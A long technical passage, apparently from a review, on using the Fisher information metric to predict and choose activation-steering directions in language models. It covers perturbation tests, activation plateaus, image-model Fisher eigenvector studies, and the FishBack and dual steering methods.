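Caching can also make the calculation wrong. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, and if a program reuses the stored results for a position it has altered, part of the change never reaches the output. Mudarisov and colleagues turn caching off.

The simplest way to check the token cut-off is to compute *x*·*Hx* for several vectors *x*, once with 1,000 tokens and once with the full vocabulary. The best prompts for this check are those on which the model is nearly certain, for the reason given earlier. Wang and colleagues say the spectrum is stable when they vary the cut-off.

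A researcher can check whether rank 50 is enough by comparing the sum of the 50 retained eigenvalues with an estimate of the full trace from random vectors. The difference is the part of the metric that the decomposition missed. Raising the rank to 100 shows whether the steering direction still changes. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* fits power laws to the singular values of its Jacobians, and a power law has no natural cutoff. GPT-2 Small is useful for testing the choice of rank because the exact answer is available there. At layer 11, where the median effective rank is 131, a rank-50 decomposition will miss part of the metric on a typical prompt, and a researcher could measure how much that changes the steering direction.

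All these checks concern the calculation of *G*. To test whether *G* predicts the output, we can run the model with and without a step of length *r* along an eigenvector with eigenvalue γ, choosing *r* so that the predicted divergence ½γ*r*² is small, such as 0.001. The measured KL divergence should be close to the prediction, and halving the step should cut it to a quarter. This comparison also needs precise arithmetic, because bfloat16 rounds token scores between 16 and 32 to multiples of 0.125, which can produce a divergence of about 0.001. A second useful test takes random steps perpendicular to all 50 retained directions. The approximate metric predicts no change for these steps, so any divergence above the numerical noise comes from the missing part of the spectrum or from higher-order effects. Shrinking the step helps distinguish the two, because only the higher-order part shrinks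 faster than the square of the step length.

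## Testing the metric against real perturbations

A step that causes a KL divergence of 0.001 can test whether a program has computed *G* correctly. But steering uses much larger steps, often a sizeable fraction of the activation's length, and the quadratic formula is exact only in the limit of small steps. A researcher therefore also needs to know how large a step can be before the prediction fails, and whether the directions that are most sensitive under *G* are still the most sensitive for larger steps.

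### Finding where the prediction fails

For a step of length *r* along a unit vector *v*, the predicted divergence is ½*r*²*v*ᵀ*Gv*. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also derives this curve for small interventions on language models. Comparing the prediction with real runs takes five steps.

1. Choose some leading eigenvectors of *G*, some trailing ones, some random directions, and some differences between activations recorded on unrelated texts.
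2. Step both ways along each direction, with lengths from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the activation's length, roughly tripling each time.
3. Run the model and record the KL divergence from the original prediction.
4. Plot the measured and predicted divergence against step length, with both axes logarithmic.
5. For each direction, note the shortest step at which the two differ by more than, say, 25 per cent.

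The predicted divergence is a straight line with slope 2 on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes it starts out flat, because a perturbation a tenth as long gives a hundredth of the divergence. *G* predicts exactly this flat start, so it is not a sign of unusual robustness.

Averaging the exact values for a step and its opposite cancels the third-order error, which changes sign with the step. In the three-token model, the estimate is 0.111 for both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The exact values are 0.097 for (1, 1) and 0.119 for (−1, −1), and their average, 0.108, is within three per cent of the estimate.

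Trailing eigenvectors are hard to test. If we accept the condition number of about 5 × 10⁷ for GPT-2 Small, a step along the last eigenvector has to be about 7,000 times as long as one along the first to produce the same predicted divergence. If a step of 0.1 per cent of the activation's length is enough along the first, the step along the last has to be about seven times the activation's length. No experiment can confirm such a small eigenvalue in the range where the formula applies. Experiments can only check that the output barely changes. This is still worth checking because a sudden change in output along a direction that supposedly has little effect is the failure that matters most for steering.

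Mudarisov and colleagues ran this kind of comparison across layers and step sizes. They report that the quadratic formula predicts the measured KL divergence well at moderate step sizes, once the signal rises above numerical noise. When they predicted changes in the ordinary training loss instead, a linear term provided nearly all the predictive power, and adding the quadratic term made almost no difference. Unlike the KL divergence, the loss has a slope at zero step, so testing *G* on changes in the loss mostly tests the gradient.

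*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives some indirect support. It follows finite perturbations of a token's activation through a language model's layers and finds that their size in the middle layers grows as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A linear response would give an exponent of exactly 1. If the final representation responds linearly, the KL divergence grows with the square of the step size until the softmax departs from its quadratic approximation. The result covers only the perturbation sizes in that experiment, and other experiments with larger steps gave quite different results.

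### Fisher directions in image models

Image researchers tested Fisher eigenvectors well before anyone used them for steering. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) used them to compare computer models of vision with human observers. The method pulls a flat metric on a model's responses back to the pixels of a photograph. The eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the changes that the model predicts will be most and least noticeable. If an observer had the same sensitivity as the model, the smallest visible amount of a distortion would be proportional to 1/√γ, where γ is its eigenvalue, so a distortion with a hundred times the eigenvalue would be visible at a tenth of the amount.

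In each of 120 trials per distortion, observers saw a photograph and a distorted version of it for one second each, then chose the more distorted one. An observer's threshold was the amount of distortion at which they chose correctly 75 per cent of the time. Each model's score was the logarithm of the ratio of the thresholds for the distortions it predicted to be least and most noticeable, averaged over observers and six photographs.

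With ten observers, early layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, scored better than deep ones. In the deep layers, even the distortions predicted to be least noticeable became easier to see. A second experiment, with 19 observers, tested models trained on human ratings of image quality. Three of them predicted held-out ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86. However, testing the extreme directions, the eigenvectors, revealed errors that did not show up on the held-out ratings. On this test, a 12-parameter model of early visual processing clearly beat both a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters and a version of VGG16 fitted to the ratings.

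These experiments assume that the metric describes the network accurately and test whether people share the network's sensitivities. Their design, in which a few extreme directions provide the strictest test, carries over to language models.

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, point out that this design can miss differences between models, because two models can have the same extreme eigenvectors and differ everywhere in between. They instead search for the pair of distortions for which relative sensitivity differs most across a group of models. For four models of early vision, this pair separated the models clearly, while random distortions hardly did. When they informally judged the images by eye, the most complete of the four models looked close to human vision, but so did the simplest, whose eigenvectors had been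 the least accurate of the four in 2017. The choice of test directions, it seems, can change which models appear to match human vision, so a test of *G* should also include eigenvectors from the middle of the spectrum.

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) tested the metric against the network's own output in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. They pulled the Fisher information of the class probabilities back to the input image and used its leading eigenvector as an adversarial perturbation, a small change chosen to make the network misclassify the image. They then compared the smallest change that fooled the network along that eigenvector with the smallest along the gradient of the loss.

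| Image set | Mean smallest change, gradient | Mean smallest change, leading eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.11 | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| ILSVRC-2012 (large photographs) | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The eigenvector does better than the loss gradient each time, by 15, 5 and 2 per cent. A narrow margin makes sense when only two classes are plausible for an image, because the metric then has only one sensitive direction, the gradient of the log-odds, and the loss gradient lies along the same line.

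Zhao and colleagues also compared the largest eigenvalue, γ, with the smallest change that fooled the classifier for 800 images. This change shrank roughly in proportion to the logarithm of γ. If every image needed the same KL divergence to change class, it would be proportional to 1/√γ instead. So the eigenvalue is useful for ranking images by how easy they are to attack, but the experiment doesn't confirm the quadratic formula at the distance where the class flips.

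They then trained a classifier to detect adversarial images from the top 20 eigenvalues, which tend to be larger for attacked images. This is plausible because an attack often pushes an image towards a class boundary, where the probabilities are more even and the Fisher information is larger. The detector's AUC (the probability that it ranks an attacked image above an unattacked one) was between 93 and 99 per cent on MNIST for five attacks, and between 80 and 99 per cent on CIFAR-10. It beat an existing detector, which combined two other measures, on nine of the ten combinations of attack and dataset. However, none of the five attacks was designed to evade it, and Zhao and colleagues cite work in which modified attacks defeated earlier detectors.

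*Canonical foliations of neural networks* (2022) later improved the attack by correcting for curvature. It splits the perturbation into two straight steps, so that the path changes direction as the metric changes, and reports a stronger attack at every perturbation size tested. The leading eigenvector at the starting point was a good direction, but not the best one for a step of finite length.

### Plateaus in language models

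In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2's output hardly changes when its activations move a little, but changes abruptly when they move further. They called the region where the output hardly changes an activation plateau.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations of two prompts after the first layer, moved from one to the other in 50 even steps, and measured how far the last layer's activation moved. In a linear network, this distance would grow at a constant rate. When the prompts ended in different kinds of word, as in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the distance barely changed near either end and jumped sharply in between. When the prompts were nearly synonymous, it grew at a nearly constant rate.

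Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with model size and training, and untrained models showed almost no jump. Hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched sign along a path that crossed only one jump, so a plateau isn't just a region where the network is exactly linear. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

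In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared the effects of perturbing GPT-2 Small in different directions at layer 6, using about two million tokens. Their steps were up to 101 units long, while two real activations are 82 units apart on average. The average KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. The local formula is quadratic, so it also starts flat, but a linear rise is slower than any quadratic. At long distances, the formula can therefore greatly overestimate the divergence as well as underestimate it.

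Lee and Heimersheim's main contribution was to correct a flawed control. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to steps towards another real activation than to steps towards an artificial one with the same mean and covariance. But both kinds of step also subtract the original activation, which itself has a large effect. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations as the direction. The real and artificial versions then gave nearly identical curves, although both changed the output more than directions chosen uniformly at random.

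For small steps, the metric can account for this. If random steps have covariance Σ, the expected KL divergence is ½tr(*G*Σ), which is larger when activations vary most along the directions the output is sensitive to. Bell uses this formula for small added noise. He does not use the quadratic formula when deleting an activation's component in the leading Fisher directions, because that step is not small under the metric.

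Lee and Heimersheim also tested directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. All of these directions changed the output more than uniformly random ones, but only some changed it more than the covariance-matched control. Directions from dictionaries that use fewer directions per activation had larger effects. The clearest plateau came from autoencoders trained to leave the model's output unchanged. Along the line from an activation to its reconstruction, the divergence stayed low up to about 50 units and then rose sharply.

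The effect of a perturbation depends on the base point as well as the direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations from sparse-autoencoder directions. These match real activations on several statistics but lack the plateaus that surround real ones. A test of *G* should therefore start from activations that real text produces.

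In the largest study so far, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues move an activation around a circle centred on the origin, which keeps its length constant, and record how fast the activation a few layers later moves. This speed is proportional to the length of a unit step along the circle under a flat metric pulled back from the later layer. In effect, they compute a metric at every point along a path instead of only at the start.

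Real activations lie in low-speed basins, with speed peaking at about 90 degrees on either side. A circle through two real activations usually crosses a ridge of high speed between them, whereas artificial activations with matched statistics tend to share one basin. Ridge height separated real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.996 in models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Some experiments removed all context except a start token to isolate the feedforward layers, but the basic pattern around single activations was similar with context.

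Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the ridges matter by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, they chose the steering strength that put the activation at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, instead of using one strength for every token. The table shows how often the most probable next token was still in a non-Chinese script, excluding punctuation and other neutral tokens.

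| Strength | Wikipedia | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| One tuned value | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Bottom of the basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

On web text, the basin rule closes over a third of the gap between the fixed strength and the best possible strength. It closes less than a tenth on Wikipedia, where the researchers had tuned the fixed strength. This is modest evidence that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another, but much of the variation in the best strength must have some other cause.

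### Why the metric at one point can't see the edge

A model with two possible outputs shows the problem. Let *t* be the size of a step as a fraction of the activation's length, and suppose the log-odds of "yes" along some direction are

$$z(t) = -3 + \frac{6}{1+e^{-20(t-0.5)}}$$

The probability of "yes" is about 5 per cent at the start and about 95 per cent past an edge at *t* = 0.5. The metric along this direction is *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of the slope of *z*, and the slope is only 0.0054 at the start.

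| Step | KL predicted from the start | Actual KL | Metric at the new point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50 | 225 |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.72 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The prediction for the full step is too low by a factor of about four million. No other way of using the starting metric would help, because the first derivative at that point contains no information about the edge. A model whose log-odds kept rising by 0.0054 per unit would have the same metric at the start, but its output would never change noticeably over this range.

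The metric is correct at every point in the table, and enormous at the edge. Recomputing it along the way would reveal the edge, provided the steps are short enough not to jump over it. When the direction is already fixed, it takes less compute to run one forward pass at each of a dozen step lengths, which gives the KL divergence directly, without derivatives.

Edges are a particular concern for steering because the inverse of *G* favours directions to which the output appears insensitive. A small eigenvalue of *G* at an activation doesn't show whether moving in the corresponding direction has little effect on the output at any distance, or only until the activation reaches the edge of a plateau.

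### The shape of the edge

A metric also predicts something about shape. Under any quadratic form, the steps that cause equal change lie on an ellipsoid. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, checked this at the edge of the plateau. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two. For each they recorded where the response near the end of the network, taken as the median over 30 short prompts, first passed a threshold. They then fitted

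$$\left(\frac{s_1}{a_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s_2}{a_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the components of the step along the two directions, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the distances to the edge along each one alone. An exponent of 2 gives an ellipse. A larger exponent makes the boundary bulge outwards, so that a mixture has to go further than either pure direction.

Gemma-2-9B belongs to the model family that Janiak and colleagues had found exceptional. In this model, directions built from contrasting prompts gave a mean exponent of 2.42, directions from a sparse autoencoder gave 2.28, and directions optimised for a large downstream effect gave 2.21. Random directions, principal components and differences between randomly paired activations all gave values between 2.03 and 2.05. The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models and when the response was measured by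 KL divergence.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim connect this with superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A quadratic form can't assign all of those features higher sensitivity than their mixtures. For example, if it assigns the same sensitivity to three feature directions 60 degrees apart in a plane, its level sets in that plane are circles, so every other direction in the plane has the same sensitivity too. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction.

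The departure from an ellipse is small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as long as a step along either one to reach the boundary, which is about six per cent longer at *p* = 2.42. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, or 12 to 15 per cent longer, and it fell towards 2 as the test directions turned away from the true features. The exponents measured in language models may therefore be underestimates, because nobody knows those models' true features. Interactions between directions could also confound the result. In a quadratic form, an interaction can push the boundary outwards for one combination of signs and inwards for the other, and the experiment swept only one combination per pair. These effects should largely cancel over hundreds of pairs, as they seem to do for the controls, but sweeping the remaining combinations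 would settle whether they do.

All of this is compatible with *G* at small steps, where the KL divergence of a smooth network has to be quadratic. Even if the exponent is near 2 at the edge, the ellipse there may differ from the one *G* gives at the centre.

The cause of the plateaus is still unsettled. Finlayson and colleagues favour error correction, in which later layers move a perturbed activation back towards the kind that text produces. Their evidence is that artificial activations increasingly behave like real ones as they pass through the layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also think error correction is likely, but note that general robustness learned in training, or a tendency to return activations to a curved surface, could produce the same plateaus.

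### Sensitivity and mechanism

A direction can have a strong effect on the output without corresponding to anything the network normally computes. In preliminary runs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent and found many that did not otherwise behave like features. Two computations can also push the output in exactly the same direction. For example, one part of a language model might raise the probability of "her" after "businesswoman" and another might do so after "queen". A measure based only on the output would treat these two computations as the same.

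Mayner tested this directly in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, using an experiment hosted by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into many simple subcomponents, which must then be grouped into mechanisms. Mayner kept the decomposition fixed and varied only the similarity measure used for grouping. The main candidate, chosen in advance, was Fisher similarity, which compares subcomponents by how they change the output. The main alternative was coactivation, which groups subcomponents that matter on the same inputs.

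The test used 20 published decompositions of small networks whose mechanisms are known from their weights. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, coactivation scored 0.992 and Fisher similarity scored −0.012. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference (Fisher minus coactivation) was −1.016 to −0.985. Under the pre-registered plan, this result counted as a refutation of the Fisher hypothesis. K-FAC, which combines output gradients with information about the layers' inputs, scored 0.248, so gradients are of some use for this purpose.

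Coactivation does have an advantage on these networks, because the subcomponents of one mechanism serve the same input feature and so tend to matter together. On 27 artificial decompositions where coactivation carried no signal, Fisher similarity scored 0.36 and coactivation about zero. Mayner treats this result as a diagnostic of the method, not as evidence that Fisher similarity is better, since coactivation wasn't working in those cases. In other constructed cases, where mechanisms had independent triggers but the same effect on the output, coactivation scored 0.48 higher than Fisher similarity, as the "her" example would suggest.

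Mayner also planned a test on a language model with 67 million parameters that required separating documents, but the training text had no document labels. Mayner instead compared how much each grouping damaged the model when used to compress it, and fixed the protocol for this amended test before seeing the results. Coactivation did less damage than K-FAC, Fisher similarity and another gradient-based measure. The write-up is undated and shows no sign of peer review, and nobody appears to have replicated the work. Still, the result on the small networks is too lopsided for chance to be a credible explanation.

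In the language model, switching off the weight groups found by coactivation lowered the log-probability of the correct token by 7 to 8 nats more than switching off those found by K-FAC or the other gradient-based measure. The gradient-based groups disturbed unrelated text less, but perhaps only because they had less effect overall. The experiment is evidence against treating the eigenvectors of *G* as the network's own units of computation. It does not test whether *G* predicts the effect of a push on an activation, because it concerns the grouping of weights.

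## Choosing a steering direction

The metric can be useful for steering even if its eigenvectors don't match the network's units of computation, because it only has to rank candidate steps by how much they change the output. A researcher can then look for the step that raises a concept score by a set amount with the least change to the output. This problem has an exact solution for small steps.

### The cheapest step for a given change in score

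A small step δ*h* raises the concept score by *q*·δ*h*, where *q* = *J*ᵀβ is the concept covector. The task is to minimise the predicted KL divergence, ½δ*h*ᵀ*G*δ*h*, among all steps with *q*·δ*h* = ρ. At the minimum, no small adjustment that keeps the score fixed can lower the divergence, so its gradient, *G*δ*h*, must be a multiple of *q*. If *G* is invertible, this gives

$$\delta h^* = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1}q}\,G^{-1}q, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{\rho^2}{2\,q^\top G^{-1}q}$$

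This is Wang and colleagues' central theorem. With the flat metric, *G* = *I*, the solution is a multiple of *q*, which is ordinary gradient steering.

The inverse divides the component of *q* along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the solution gives more weight to directions that raise the probe's score while barely changing the output. However, the score is only a proxy for the concept. If a direction raised the score without affecting any token's probability, the formula would favour it above all others, and steering along it would not change the model's behaviour. A fair test therefore has to compare methods at the same concept probability among the output tokens, not at the same probe score.

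### When least total change means least off-target change

The formula minimises the total change in the output, including the intended part, but people who steer models usually want to minimise the unintended part. Minimising the total change also minimises the unintended part under a condition that *The Information Geometry of Softmax* states for the final representation and Wang and colleagues extend to earlier layers.

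Describe a concept by pairs of tokens, such as "father" and "mother", that differ only in the concept. Suppose the probability of each paired token is the product of two factors, one for the form (male or female) and one for the content (parent, sibling and so on). Call the distribution over forms $P^W$. The distribution over contents, $P^Z$, treats each pair as one item and each neutral token, such as "friend", as an item of its own. The KL divergence then splits into two parts:

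$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p)=m_0\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^W_0\,\|\,P^W)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^Z_0\,\|\,P^Z)$$

Here $m_0$ is the total probability of the paired tokens before steering. Once we fix the concept probability we want, the first term is the same for every candidate step, so the step with the least total change also has the least change in content.

The order of the distributions matters for this argument. With the divergence from "after" to "before", the multiplier is the paired tokens' total probability after steering. The step can change that total, so minimising this divergence tends to move probability from the paired tokens to unrelated ones.

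The factorisation is also a strong assumption. If "runs" is nine times as likely as "run", "walks" must be nine times as likely as "walk", and the same must hold for every other pair. This must be true at every candidate end point as well as at the start. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which the condition holds at the starting activation but nowhere else on the path. In a real model the two kinds of change are at best approximately aligned, and experiments have to establish how closely.

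### What the flat metric costs

Any other step that produces the same change in score can be written as δ*h*\* + *e*, where *q*·*e* = 0. Because *G*δ*h*\* is a multiple of *q*, the cross term vanishes, and the extra cost is

$$\frac12\,e^\top Ge=\frac12\sum_i\gamma_i e_i^2$$

where $e_i$ is the component of the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\gamma_i$. Large errors along insensitive directions cost almost nothing. A steering vector can therefore point in a very different direction from the optimum and still perform well, which makes cosine similarity to the optimum a poor measure of its quality.

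For the flat step, let $w_i$ be the share of *q*'s squared length along eigenvector *i*. Its cost divided by the optimal cost is

$$R=\frac{(q^\top Gq)(q^\top G^{-1}q)}{(q^\top q)^2}=\Big(\sum_i w_i\gamma_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\gamma_i}\Big)$$

*R* equals 1 when *q* lies along a single eigenvector, however uneven the rest of the spectrum is.

The largest possible value follows from a short argument. Every eigenvalue lies between $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$, so $(\gamma-\gamma_{\min})(\gamma-\gamma_{\max})\le 0$. Dividing by γ and rearranging gives

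$$\gamma+\frac{\gamma_{\min}\gamma_{\max}}{\gamma}\le\gamma_{\min}+\gamma_{\max}$$

Averaging with the weights $w_i$ limits the sum of two positive numbers, and their product is largest when they are equal. Therefore

$$R\le\frac{(\gamma_{\min}+\gamma_{\max})^2}{4\gamma_{\min}\gamma_{\max}}=\frac{(1+\kappa)^2}{4\kappa}$$

where κ is the condition number of *G*. The flat step reaches this ceiling when half of *q*'s squared length lies along the most sensitive eigenvector and half along the least sensitive one.

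For large κ the ceiling is about κ/4. The smallest median condition number that Wang and colleagues report, 2,900 on Qwen3-8B, gives a ceiling of about 725, and the GPT-2 Small values give ceilings above ten million. The measured gains over flat steering are mostly below 3, so the ceiling is far too high to predict them. In practice, the gain depends on how *q* is spread over the spectrum.

The same algebra applies when a method uses any other wrong metric *M* in place of *G*. The relevant condition number is then that of the mismatch $G^{1/2}M^{-1}G^{1/2}$, so a metric that is wrong only by a uniform factor still gives the optimal direction. The first version of the preprint used this result to present CAA, ActAdd and other methods as steering under various implicit metrics. The revision acknowledges that such a metric exists for any direction that changes the concept, so finding one is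 uninformative. For a fixed vector *v*, such as CAA's difference of means, the revision gives the cost ratio directly as (*v*ᵀ*Gv*)(*q*ᵀ*G*⁻¹*q*)/(*q*·*v*)².

### A worked example two layers below the output

The toy model with three tokens and two linear layers shows the benefit of the better direction. Each layer multiplies the activation's first number by 1.5 and its second by 0.5, so the Jacobian of the two layers together has 2.25 and 0.25 on its diagonal. With β = (1, −1), the concept score is the log-odds of the first token against the second, and the covector is *q* = (2.25, −0.25).

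| | Flat step | Optimal step |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the steered layer | ρ(0.439, −0.049) | ρ(0.222, −2.000) |
| Change in λ | ρ(0.988, −0.012) | ρ(0.5, −0.5) |
| Second-order cost | 0.110ρ² | 0.083ρ² |
| Length | 0.44ρ | 2.01ρ |

The flat step's squared length under the metric is 32 per cent greater than the optimal step's. For a metric with this condition number, 109, it could be up to 28 times as large. The actual ratio is much smaller because only 0.3 per cent of *q*'s squared Euclidean length lies along the insensitive eigenvector.

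For ρ = 1, the exact probabilities are as follows. All three interventions raise the log-odds by exactly 1.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Flat step | 0.575 | 0.211 | 0.214 | 0.118 |
| Optimal step under *G* | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.082 |
| Exact minimum | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.333 | 0.080 |

The flat step works almost entirely by raising the first token's score, which lowers the probability of both other tokens. The third token loses more than a third of its probability, although it is unrelated to the concept. The optimal step raises the first token's score and lowers the second's by the same amount, which leaves the third token's probability nearly unchanged.

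The optimal step moves the second number a long way because the layers shrink that number to a quarter of its size. This makes the optimal step about 4.6 times as long as the flat one. In general, the ratio of the two lengths is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between *q* and *G*⁻¹*q*. The extra length does no harm here because both layers are linear. In a real network, a longer step is more likely to leave the region where the Jacobian is accurate, and a direction that looks insensitive at the start may reach a region where the output changes sharply.

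### Dual steering at the final representation

The last row of the table is the result of dual steering, which *The Information Geometry of Softmax* introduced at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The method describes an output distribution by its average unembedding row, $\bar w$, instead of by λ. These averages are the dual coordinates, and steering follows a straight line in them:

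$$\bar w(\lambda_t)=\bar w(\lambda_0)+t\beta$$

In the toy model, the dual coordinates are the probabilities of the first two tokens. Adding a positive multiple of (1, −1) to them moves probability from the second token to the first and leaves the third token's probability unchanged.

The rule minimises the KL divergence for steps of any size. As a function of the end point λ, the divergence is *A*(λ) − $\bar w(\lambda_0)$·λ plus a constant, where *A* is the log-normaliser, so its gradient is $\bar w(\lambda)-\bar w(\lambda_0)$. Where the divergence is smallest on the plane β·λ = *c*, the gradient must be perpendicular to the plane, and so a multiple of β. For a small step, $\bar w$ changes by *H*Δλ, so Δλ is proportional to *H*⁻¹β. This is the general formula with *J* = *I*.

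The average row can't leave the region spanned by the vocabulary's rows. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "father" and "uncle", *H* contains almost no variation between male and female tokens, and the equation for the step may have no solution. The practical algorithm therefore takes many short steps with a ridge added to *H*. The first steps tend to spread the probability over more tokens, which gives *H* more variation along the concept direction.

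The main experiments used Google's language model Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images through a softmax. The language concepts were three verb inflections and English to French, with more than 300 token pairs. The image concepts included changes of colour, shape and object, such as "dog" to "cat". The researchers compared dual and flat steering at equal concept probability. They measured side effects by the total probability of the paired tokens, the KL divergence between the content distributions, and changes in the ranking of contents.

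Dual steering did better on all three. In one example, which steered "a photo of one cat" towards "dog", flat steering temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog together the most likely image, while dual steering moved probability directly from cat pictures to dog pictures.

Flat steering sometimes did nearly as well, especially when the direction was the difference between two mean representations. That difference is already a step, so it doesn't need a metric to convert it into one. Even then, flat steering often changed the ranking of the contents.

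Contrary to the probe assumption, dual steering usually produced a lower concept probability than natural text with the same probe score. Some of the movement raised the probe's score without a corresponding change in the tokens, which is the risk of minimising output change while relying on an imperfect probe. Because the comparison was at equal concept probability, dual steering had to move the activations further to make up the difference, but it still caused fewer side effects.

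### FishBack at earlier layers

Wang and colleagues tested their method, FishBack, on third-person, progressive and past-tense verb forms in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each concept, they used pairs of verb forms in which both forms are single tokens. From natural sentences, they kept positions where the three most likely next tokens all belonged to the concept's pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They then used each method to steer the model towards concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

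They tuned the step size separately for each method. Where a method's path overshot a target probability, they used bisection to find the crossing point, so that all methods were compared at the same concept probability. They scored each method by its off-target divergence. The baselines were CAA, ActAdd, ITI, ReFT (which trains a small intervention on activations) and Representation Surgery (which minimizes the size of the change, measured as straight-line distance).

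The table gives the median ratio of each competitor's off-target divergence to FishBack's, so a value above 1 means FishBack's divergence was typically lower. The figures for the larger models cover only early and middle layers.

| Model | Individual methods | Best of the five in each case | Flat-metric ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.42 to 6.52 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2 to 3.5 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
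| Qwen3-8B | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.49 | 2.45 |

The column for the best of the five is a demanding comparison because it sets FishBack against whichever method did best on each prompt, which nobody knows in advance. On GPT-2 Small, FishBack won 64 per cent of these comparisons. The first version of the preprint reported a median of 1.5 and a win rate of 72 per cent against the strongest competitor in each case.

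The ablation in the last column is the best evidence about the metric. It recomputes *q* at every step, as FishBack does, but moves along *q* alone. On GPT-2 Small, FishBack improves on ActAdd by a factor of 6.5 but on the ablation by only 1.3. Most of its advantage over ActAdd therefore comes from something other than the metric, probably from following each prompt's own gradient instead of adding one fixed vector. Wang and colleagues write that the gap between FishBack and the ablation accounts for most of the gap between FishBack and the fixed methods. This is plausible for CAA, where FishBack's gain is a factor of 1.42, but not for ActAdd.

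FishBack's advantage over the ablation is fairly consistent across conditions. After correction for multiple tests, it was significant in 38 of 48 combinations of concept, layer and target on GPT-2 Small, 20 of 36 on Llama-3-8B and 24 of 36 on Qwen3-8B. These counts include the deepest layers, where the gain largely disappears on the two larger models. The pooled medians are less reliable than they look because the same sentences appear at several layers, so the cases are not independent.

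### FishBack doesn't apply the closed-form optimum

The theorem gives *G*⁻¹*q*, but FishBack takes a different step. It solves for the regularised direction, (*G* + ε*I*)⁻¹*q*, and then replaces the result with

$$\delta=c\,\hat q+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\hat n$$

where $\hat q$ is the unit vector along *q* and $\hat n$ is the unit vector along the part of the solution perpendicular to *q*. The constant *c* is 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models. The reason Wang and colleagues give is that the solved direction can have such a small component along *q* that reaching a target would take impractically large steps.

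This is a sensible compromise in the toy model. With *c* = 0.3, the step is 3.3 times as long as the flat step instead of 4.6 times, and keeps 92 per cent of the improvement. With *c* = 0.5, it is twice as long and keeps 63 per cent.

The reason also holds at the early layers of GPT-2 Small, where the median cosine between *q* and the solved direction is 0.13 at layer 3 and 0.19 at layer 6. It doesn't hold on the larger models, where the median cosines are between 0.68 and 0.87. Because these are above 0.5, fixing the component at 0.5 makes the perpendicular correction larger than in the solved direction, by a factor of about 1.6 to 2 at the early and middle layers.

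Under the quadratic model, that should remove most of the benefit. For a fixed change in score, the cost is a parabola in the size of the correction, with its minimum at the solved value. Doubling the solved correction therefore gives the same cost as the flat step, which has no correction. The measured gains of 1.79 and 2.45 need another explanation. The ridge may have made the solved correction too small, so that enlarging it brought the step closer to the true optimum. Or off-target divergence may not follow the total cost closely. At the deepest layers tested on the two larger models, the correction is 2.5 to 3 times the solved one, and overshooting might partly explain why the advantage disappears there.

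The experiments support using the metric to correct a gradient step, but they don't test the closed-form direction. Testing that direction and several values of *c* on the same cases would separate the effects of the two methods.

### What the off-target score misses

The off-target divergence ignores the paired tokens, so it is only one of three parts of the full change in content:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^Z_0\,\|\,P^Z)=d(m_0\,\|\,m)+m_0D_{\text{pair}}+(1-m_0)D_{\text{off}}$$

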